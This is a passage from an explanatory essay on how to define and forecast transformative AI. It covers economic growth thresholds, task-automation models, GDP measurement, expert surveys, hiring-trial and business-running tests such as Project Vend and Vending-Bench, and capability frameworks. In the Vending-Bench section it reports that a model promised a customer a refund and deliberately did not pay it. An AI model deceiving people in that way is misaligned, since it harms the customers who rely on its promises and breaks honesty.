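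| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | Nadella, for the world |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | Lower end of Cotra's range, as Davidson gives it |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Davidson's "explosive growth" |

The world economy's growth rate has risen tenfold before, but slowly. In the data Davidson uses, it first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise would take it to 30%. Nadella asked for "Industrial Revolution type of growth", but on these figures the world economy grew by less than 3% a year throughout the industrial revolution, so even his lower threshold is much higher than the growth rate of that period.

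None of the three specified how long the growth must last. Growth in a single year could be misleading, for example if factories reopened after a war or a pandemic, so an average over several years would be a better test.

Cotra also forecast growth only indirectly, by estimating when developers could afford to train a single model that would cause the transition if people used copies of it everywhere. To judge how capable that model had to be, she imagined a "virtual human" that could do whatever a remote worker can, at about the same quality, speed and cost, which she thought would be more than enough. Her forecast therefore assumes that automating remote work would make the economy grow about ten times faster, and many growth economists doubt this.

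### Why automating most work may not be enough

Suppose a clinic employs 50 clerks and 50 nurses, and every patient needs an hour of record-keeping and an hour of nursing. A machine then takes over the records at no cost. If the clerks leave, the clinic treats no more patients than before, because it still has only 50 nurses. If they all retrain as nurses, it can treat twice as many, and after that it can expand only by finding more nurses.

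The same reasoning applies to a whole economy that needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over a share *s* of the work, the displaced workers can move to the remaining 1 − *s*, which raises output to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating half of all work can therefore at most double output. That one-time doubling amounts to growth of about 7% a year if spread over a decade, or 2.3% a year over 30 years.

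Growth of 10% a year for a decade multiplies output by 2.6, which requires *s* to reach 0.61. Growth of 30% a year multiplies it by 13.8, which requires *s* to reach about 0.93. If ordinary growth of 3% a year also continued, 0.90 would be enough. A second decade at 30% would require machines to do 99.5% of the work by the end. So a system could do "most" economically valuable work, even on a demanding reading of "most", and still not produce growth of 30% a year.

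This limit assumes that automated tasks cost nothing, not even for chips and electricity, and that freed workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. Both assumptions are optimistic, since few bookkeepers could work as electricians without retraining. The limit also assumes that *s* is a share of working hours, that equipment for the remaining tasks expands along with the workforce, and that nothing else raises productivity. But the calculation is too pessimistic if people can replace some of the expensive tasks with more of the cheap ones.

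Economists measure how easily one task can substitute for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is 0 if tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use it to ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises to (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level.

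Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker can do on a computer, and that this work makes up a third of GDP. GDP would then rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

Cotra expected a virtual human to double the economy within a couple of years. The contrast is a little unfair to her, because Jones and Tonetti's exercise leaves the replaced workers idle and allows for no new equipment or discoveries. If labour is the only input and the replaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks, their formula has to be multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), which gives (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ)):

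| σ | Rise in output when half of work is automated | Yearly growth over a decade | Share to automate for 30% a year for a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 10% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 15% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 32% | 48% |

So whether automating half of all work is enough to reach Davidson's threshold depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 fits their account of the past, but nobody can be sure it will hold for AI.

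### New machines and faster research

Investment could also raise the limit. Once machines can do every task, output no longer depends on the number of workers, and new machines can help build more machines. The growth rate is then the share of output invested times the yearly output from each dollar of capital, minus the depreciation rate.

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with 20% of output invested, 40 cents of annual output per dollar of capital, and 5% depreciation. Even under full automation, growth would then be 20% × 0.4 − 5% = 3% a year. To reach 30% growth at the same rate of investment, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year. If people invested half of all output, 70 cents would be enough. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts that growth will speed up once human cognitive work is no longer essential, but that physical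 capital will become the new bottleneck. Full automation therefore removes one limit on growth without guaranteeing any particular rate. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, it leads to explosive growth because the machines also keep improving.

Those improvements come from research, which is central to Davidson's argument. He says that for most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Two factories can use the same idea at once, so doubling the workers, machines and stock of ideas more than doubles output. Growth therefore accelerated. This feedback loop broke down around 1880, when richer families in the leading economies began having fewer children. If AI systems could do research, more output would again lead to more researchers, and growth could accelerate as it did before.

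Research can also have bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI that improves AI, and finds that a shortage of human labour, computing power or data could weaken this feedback loop. If progress depends on large experiments, a laboratory with a million automated researchers may still have to wait for its computers to run them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that smarter systems are not enough if the number of automated researchers stays fixed. Each system must also use less computing power, so that the same computers can run more of them, much as population growth once supplied more human researchers.

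These obstacles may not prevent very fast growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in a model by Davidson and colleagues can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate. He expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, according to an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Their figure would raise world growth only from 3% to 3.7%, at which rate the economy would take 19 years to double.

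Acemoglu combined evidence on which tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it reduces their cost. Suppose AI helps with tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs and cuts the cost of each by 15%. The total saving is 0.75% of the economy's costs, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade. (These inputs are illustrative, not Acemoglu's.) No plausible saving on 5% of costs could bring growth near 30%.

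At the other extreme, Davidson considers AI that can replace people very effectively both in producing goods and in research. Jones and Tonetti list models in which automating both can lead to explosive growth, including a 2025 model from Epoch AI, a research institute. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended*, reports a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. This matches the "ten times faster" growth that Cotra described to Filan, but it is below the 20–30% in Davidson's account of her definition because the simulation starts from a lower growth rate.

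The estimates therefore differ most in the range of work that AI takes over, especially whether it includes research. Acemoglu estimates what AI will save on a limited set of tasks over ten years, while Davidson considers what would happen without those limits. Both could be right if a decade of small gains came before the systems Davidson describes.

Jones and Tonetti vary this assumption within a single model. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task in finite time, growth explodes. However, if machines improve at the average pace of American business, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. Growth figures from the first decades would therefore not show which path the economy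 was on.

The pace of automation matters more in the short run. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth would exceed 6% a year by 2030. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) infers growth of 13% by 2040 from this scenario, which would pass Nadella's threshold but not Davidson's. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. But this scenario starts at 4.2%, about twice the long-run American rate, so the economy does not seem to be on that path yet.

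Jones and Tonetti's figures are also provisional. They asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks each industry had automated at different dates, and warned in their January draft that these estimates were the weakest part of their results. The gain for 2060 was 19% in that draft and 13% in the March one.

Historical growth rates give some support to both sides. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Charles Jones's argument that American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year despite the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has risen far less. Davidson accepts that growth has been steady at 2%, but replies that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration, given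 how much growth rose over 10,000 years.

He also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that yearly growth in income per person would average less than 5% until 2100. The survey did not mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes, which weakens it as evidence. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He put the chance that growth slows until the economy takes about 50 years to double at 25% or more.

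The slow-growth models seem more convincing for the next decade because they rely on what firms have done with new machines. They are much less informative about AI that can do everything people can. With such AI, growth would depend mainly on which tasks take longest to automate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks holding it back, though he suspects that serious risks could come sooner.

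Physical work is an obvious candidate. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that even if computing power grew without limit, human labour would still be needed if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any cost. If the task were only very expensive to automate, growth in computing power would eventually remove that need.

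In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the last bottleneck to be checking machines' work. Machines can write a thousand contracts in the time a lawyer takes to read one, so the lawyer's time limits how many contracts a careful firm can sign.

### What output statistics miss

Even a large change in what AI does for people may not show up as growth. If a household pays an adviser $200 to prepare its tax return and next year gets equally good help from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $200 at first, although the household is no worse off. GDP recovers when the household spends the money on something else, but it never includes the free advice at its old price. Ruan (2026) argues more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even if its benefit is immense.

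Falling prices create a further problem, because statisticians use prices to add up different kinds of output. Suppose an economy spends $50 billion on office work and $50 billion on personal care. In one year, AI triples the amount of office work and cuts its price by 95%, while the amount and price of care stay the same. At the old prices, output rises 100%, from $100 billion to $200 billion. At the new prices, it rises less than 10%, from $52.5 billion to $57.5 billion.

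The United States uses an average of the two methods, which gives 48%. So the same year could pass Davidson's threshold or miss even Nadella's, depending on which method the tester uses. Statisticians must also decide whether an AI's legal advice is the same product as a lawyer's at a lower price. If they treat it as a new product, the figures may never include the fall in price.

Timing can also distort measured growth. Ruan reviews work on the "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on retraining staff and reorganising before a new technology pays off. National accounts miss much of this investment, so measured productivity looks too low at first. Catalini and colleagues describe an error in the other direction. When firms sell work that nobody has checked properly, such as plausible but wrong reports, measured output rises while hidden mistakes accumulate.

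Finally, agencies revise their estimates for years as they receive tax records and fuller business surveys. In the United States the most thorough revisions come about once every five years, and some poorer countries take much longer. A panel that declared transformative AI from the first estimates might later have to withdraw the declaration. If it waited five years for thorough revisions, a world economy growing at 30% a year would already be 3.7 times its original size.

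## Definitions written for expert forecasts and hiring trials

A forecaster needs a definition that lets someone decide, on the closing date, whether the event has happened. If one economist gives "AGI by 2040" a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, they may disagree about the technology or only about the term, and nobody can score either forecast until the term is defined. Some questions about AI are easy to settle. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, mentions a question about what share of American working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Experts expected 18% and the public 10%, and a survey of workers could show which group was closer.

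AGI is harder because the question concerns an ability. Researchers who run surveys and contests have tried several wordings:

| Source of the wording | Work that machines must be able to do | Standard they must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2019 | Over 90% of the tasks in O*NET | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
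| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | Every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Open Philanthropy's essay contest, 2023 | Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | Roughly human cost or less, after quick and affordable training |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |

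### From most professions to every task

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a definition based on what a machine can do. They avoided "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" because familiar terms might have put off some respondents or tied the survey to one camp.

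One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", which could refer to most professions or to the professions most working people do. If 60 of a country's 800 professions employed more than half of its workers, a machine that could do those 60 would meet the definition on the second reading, though it could do only 7.5% of the professions.

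They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the field's 100 most-cited authors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only those 29 were leading experts, and that the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, a specialised area of the field.

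AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, kept the term in its surveys but made the definition much more demanding. Its definition is met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents have to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider feasibility, not adoption.

Using one name for two definitions has caused mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses the older definition's wording to describe AI Impacts' results. Its readers could mistake a forecast of when AI will beat workers at every task for a forecast of when it will match a typical person in most professions.

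The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) comes closest to a test that someone could run. It specifies the list of tasks, the fraction of them that machines must perform, the person they must beat and the year that person was working. It also allows machines to meet the standard "collectively", so a large set of narrow machines would qualify, as in the simplest reading of Nilsson's employment test. A tester would still have to try a sample of O*NET's 19,000 tasks, but would have little left to interpret.

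### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

AI Impacts has asked about both tasks and occupations since 2016. In autumn 2023 it invited around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one random group the question about every task, and 1,714 people answered. They asked another random group when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and 774 answered. Because the groups were random, differences between the researchers in them are unlikely to explain a large difference in the answers.

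Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 when the question covered every task and 2116 when it covered every occupation.

The two groups differed far less about the earliest plausible dates. The combined forecasts reached a 10% probability in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years instead of 69.

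The years 2047 and 2116, often called medians, are when the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the dates the middle respondent gave. Averaging probabilities gives sceptics a lot of influence over the result. If 40% of respondents see almost no chance of an event this century, the other 60% must give it an average probability of about 83% for the combined forecast to reach 50%. A modest rise in the number of sceptics can therefore move the date by decades. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement.

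The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question about every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

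### Why the two dates differ

As defined, the two events are almost the same. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and making incisions, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able, or very nearly able, to do the whole job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they offer several possible explanations.

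The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but the question about occupations did not, so respondents could allow for wars and collapses. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap. It would explain more only if a great many researchers expected a disruption that set AI back by decades.

Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including physical work, or may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. Grace and colleagues take such misreadings seriously because AI Impacts had tested its questions by asking people to think aloud while answering. However, when respondents named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare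 practitioners with 56. If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more manual jobs and fewer computing jobs. Another group of respondents put the 50% date for wiring a new house only 17 years away.

The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last. The question about "every task" covers just as many difficult cases but doesn't prompt people to think of them. A researcher who answers it with ordinary office tasks in mind will give an earlier date than one who has just thought about the hardest job to automate. AI Impacts could check this by asking a third random group about all occupations without the earlier questions.

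Whatever its cause, the gap limits what can be learned about AGI from a survey date. A newspaper could report the same survey as "experts expect AI to beat humans at everything by 2047" or "experts expect human jobs to last until 2116". Definitions that use the word "every" are particularly affected, because a single task or occupation that doesn't yet meet the standard is enough to delay the event, and respondents have to guess which one that will be.

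### The newest dates

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the date for every task is now 2042 and the date for every occupation is 2098. The table compares all four rounds. The occupation date for the 2016 round comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

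| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has shrunk by almost half since 2022, but both dates have also moved closer, so the smaller gap may not mean that researchers have begun to read the two questions alike. Measured as a ratio, the inconsistency is as large as ever. In 2022 the wait for every occupation was 3.7 times as long as the wait for every task, and in 2024 it was 4.1 times as long (74 years against 18).

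The new figures were also 21 months old when they were published. The response rate had dropped to 10%, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recently surveyed a different group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a round held in April and May, in which AGI meant AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts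 and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

These dates look close to AI Impacts' 2042, but they assume AGI arrives this century. A person who held both of the experts' median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so that person's 50% date would be later. The institute's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' because it leaves out physical work, but harder than many because it requires AI to beat someone better than nine in ten professionals. It also specifies that the panel decides whether AGI has arrived, although this means the experts are partly predicting their own future opinions.

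Definitions with a lower bar lead to earlier forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that defined AGI without reference to paid work, as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% thought it already existed, whereas other researchers, asked about occupations, put full automation at the end of the century. The poll's sample is too small to show much about the field.

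### What each condition does to a forecast

Surveys show that wording matters, but not which words matter most. An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest makes the effect easier to trace. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), put it at 0.4%.

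They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the ten estimates. The last row below combines five of them.

| Condition | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| The systems learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Computing costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
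| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation, caution prompted by AI, war, pandemics and depressions do not derail progress | 38% | 0.4% |

The contest asked only what AI "can" be trained to do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems must already exist and be deployed at scale by 2043, which turns a capability definition into something close to an effect definition. A reader who rejects that interpretation could drop the last two rows, which have most to do with deployment, and get 2.3%, still well below the judges' lowest estimate.

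The condition on cost lowers the forecast more than any other single estimate. Without it, the total would be 2.5% instead of 0.4%. But wording cannot fully explain the disagreement with other experts, because AI Impacts' question about every task is at least as strict about cost, and the researchers who answered it in the same year gave a 50% chance by 2047. They must have expected much cheaper computing or thought less carefully about the cost.

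Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that each estimate already assumes success in the steps before it. People find it hard to fully assume that earlier steps have succeeded, though. Anyone who imagines machines that learn faster than humans should probably also expect those machines to help with chips and robots, and small increases in several estimates compound quickly. If each estimate were a quarter higher, capped at 100%, the combined probability would be about 2.5%.

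### Letting an employer decide

In Ben Mann's "economic Turing test", an employer tries out an agent for a set period, such as one to three months, and decides whether to hire it before learning that it is a machine. The agent passes for that job if the employer chooses to hire it. The threshold is passing in half of all jobs, weighted by money.

The trial settles several points that the charter's definition leaves open. Before hiring an agent, employers compare its speed, mistakes and need for supervision with those of other candidates. They also expect to pay a normal wage because the trial hides the fact that the agent is a machine, whereas many firms would knowingly accept a mediocre machine bookkeeper for $10 a month.

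Testers can hide whether a worker is a person or a machine only in jobs that people can do without ever meeting their employer, so they couldn't run a blind trial of a robot roofer. For physical jobs, they could tell employers which one they are getting, but the result would then depend partly on how employers and their customers feel about machines.

The test would also be slow and expensive. A tester could draw jobs at random, giving better-paid work a proportionally higher chance of selection, and count the passes. With 100 trials, each lasting up to three months, 60 passes would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That would be just enough to conclude that the true share is above half, but 55 passes would be too few.

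Nobody appears to have attempted this on any scale. Companies make related claims about single occupations. For example, Fletcher and Khan cite Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying that Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top engineers. This is an employer's opinion of Claude's work, but it covers only one part of an engineer's job, and Anthropic sells Claude.

### Running a business

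In a 2023 article for MIT Technology Review, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test based on market earnings instead of an employer's judgment. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could open the bank account, sign documents and approve certain steps. Suleyman called the ability this would show "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expected to come before AGI.

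The result is easy to judge if the testers agree whether the $1 million means sales or profit, but a single success would prove little. If 100 agents each staked $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of returning $1 million, about ten would pass. Testers would need repeated runs, and the average return would be more informative than the best one. The test also shares a weakness with the $100 billion threshold in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, because an equally able rival selling the same product could eliminate the profit.

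Anthropic tried something similar on a much smaller scale in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. The model chose the stock, set the prices, emailed suppliers and chatted with customers, while people filled the shelves. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts, ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800.

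Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business. This amounts to failing an economic Turing test, although Anthropic knew it was judging a model. In a second phase, described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, but staff could still persuade them to consider bad deals. By then, an employer might have kept the agent on under supervision.

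Vending-Bench, also from Andon Labs, simulates the shop so that different models face the same conditions. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets its prices. In the first version, published in February 2025, the best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Even good models failed in some runs, typically after they misread a delivery date and never recovered. A second version runs for a simulated year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000. Andon Labs also found that this model had promised a customer a refund and deliberately not paid it.

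Turning $500 into $8,000 is a sixteenfold gain, more than the tenfold gain Suleyman asked for. But the agent had a year rather than a few months, started with 1/200 of the capital, and dealt with customers and suppliers that were software. A single vending machine has a limited number of customers, so an owner who put $100,000 into it would not get $1.6 million back. To pass Suleyman's test, an agent would have to find a product that many more people want, which Vending-Bench does not require.

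## The case for defining general AI without economics

The result of Suleyman's test depends on demand, competition and law as well as on the agent's ability. A machine may draft contracts as well as any lawyer, but its drafts are worth little where courts accept only a licensed lawyer's signature, even though the machine is just as able there as anywhere else. Critics of economic definitions therefore argue that economic value is a fact about a market and cannot be used to judge whether a mind or a machine is intelligent.

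Under an economic definition, a machine can stop counting as AGI because it has made the work it does less scarce, and so less valuable. Suppose a town pays $10 million a year in wages, $5.5 million of it for office work, and a machine outperforms people at all the office work and nothing else. Measured by wages, the machine outperforms people at 55% of the town's work, which is "most" of it. Competition from the machine then halves total pay for office work to $2.75 million, while other wages stay the same. The machine is as capable as before, but it now outperforms people at only 38% of the town's work by value.

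Economic value and intelligence can also differ in simpler ways. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without thinking as well as people do, and that it could match human thinking in areas where nobody is paid. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

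### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known alternative. It rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare its written English only with that of fluent writers. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

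Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Deep Blue performed at the Exceptional level, but only at chess. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues classified the 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

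"Levels of AGI" objects to the definition in OpenAI's charter partly because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, though it accepts that such abilities can show up indirectly, for example in the sales of a novel. It also argues that an economic definition implies deployment, since a system realises its value only when somebody uses it. That objection works against a threshold of realised profit but is weak against the charter, which is usually read as defining a capability. The paper's own framework would count a system that could replace workers, even if the law barred its use.

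Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark. They leave open which tasks count and what proportion a system must pass, though they expect that proportion to be very high and probably below 100%. This makes "most" as ambiguous in their definition as it is in the charter. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100, the 70th on another 25 and the 30th on the last 15. It is an Expert AGI if the required proportion is just over half, a Competent AGI if it is 80%, and only an Emerging AGI if it is 90%.

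According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected that the framework has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five grades of generality as well.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give people and machines the same secret tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of the people each machine beats on each faculty. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who are easier to beat than skilled adults. A machine could answer medical questions better than most of the sample and still be far worse than a typical doctor.

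Burnell and colleagues give no scores for real systems, partly because good tests of learning, attention and social cognition are scarce. Google DeepMind announced a public contest to build such tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

### A score for each ability

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score real systems against that definition. They use ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many tests vary together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be AGI.

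| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

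A tester might check long-term storage, for example, by showing the system a film and asking about the plot a week later. Both models scored zero on this ability. These scores are a poor guide to the much newer systems of autumn 2026, but they show how uneven a machine's abilities can be. Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting all ten scores, because a system with a total of 90 points but no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia.

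"A Definition of AGI" also admits that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together make up 30% of the total. If they made up 60%, with the other seven abilities sharing the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If they made up 10%, it would score 46%. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under any weighting, so whether a system qualifies as AGI depends on which abilities are listed, not on their weights. The list leaves out movement and touch.

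Hendrycks and colleagues say their measure does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and cheaply that human labour becomes obsolete. So they accept that an economic threshold is worth naming, but they don't want to call it AGI.

### How quickly a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet would object to both the charter and much of that table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training the program on enormous amounts of data. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players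 found strategies that reliably defeated it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher the more a task differs from anything it has encountered, and lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needs. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar filing scheme, and both end up sorting 95% of documents correctly, but one needed 20 examples and the other 20,000. An employer might value them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. His definition is close to Nilsson's goal of systems that people could teach any job.

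For the scores to be valid, testers have to keep the tasks secret from both the system and its developers. Chollet would also exclude abilities that people acquire through long experience, such as reading and writing. Excluding knowledge and mathematics as well would lower GPT-5's score from 57 points to 28 out of the remaining 70.

The ARC-AGI tests apply his view through puzzles and games that need little prior knowledge. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second version's secret puzzles, which people find easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, but on the third version, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

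Chollet's definition supplies a scale but no threshold for AGI. It also may not cover all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue broadly sympathetic to him, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. It also asks what "efficiency" means, which matters for any system that learns from few examples but uses a lot of electricity.

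### Whose work counts

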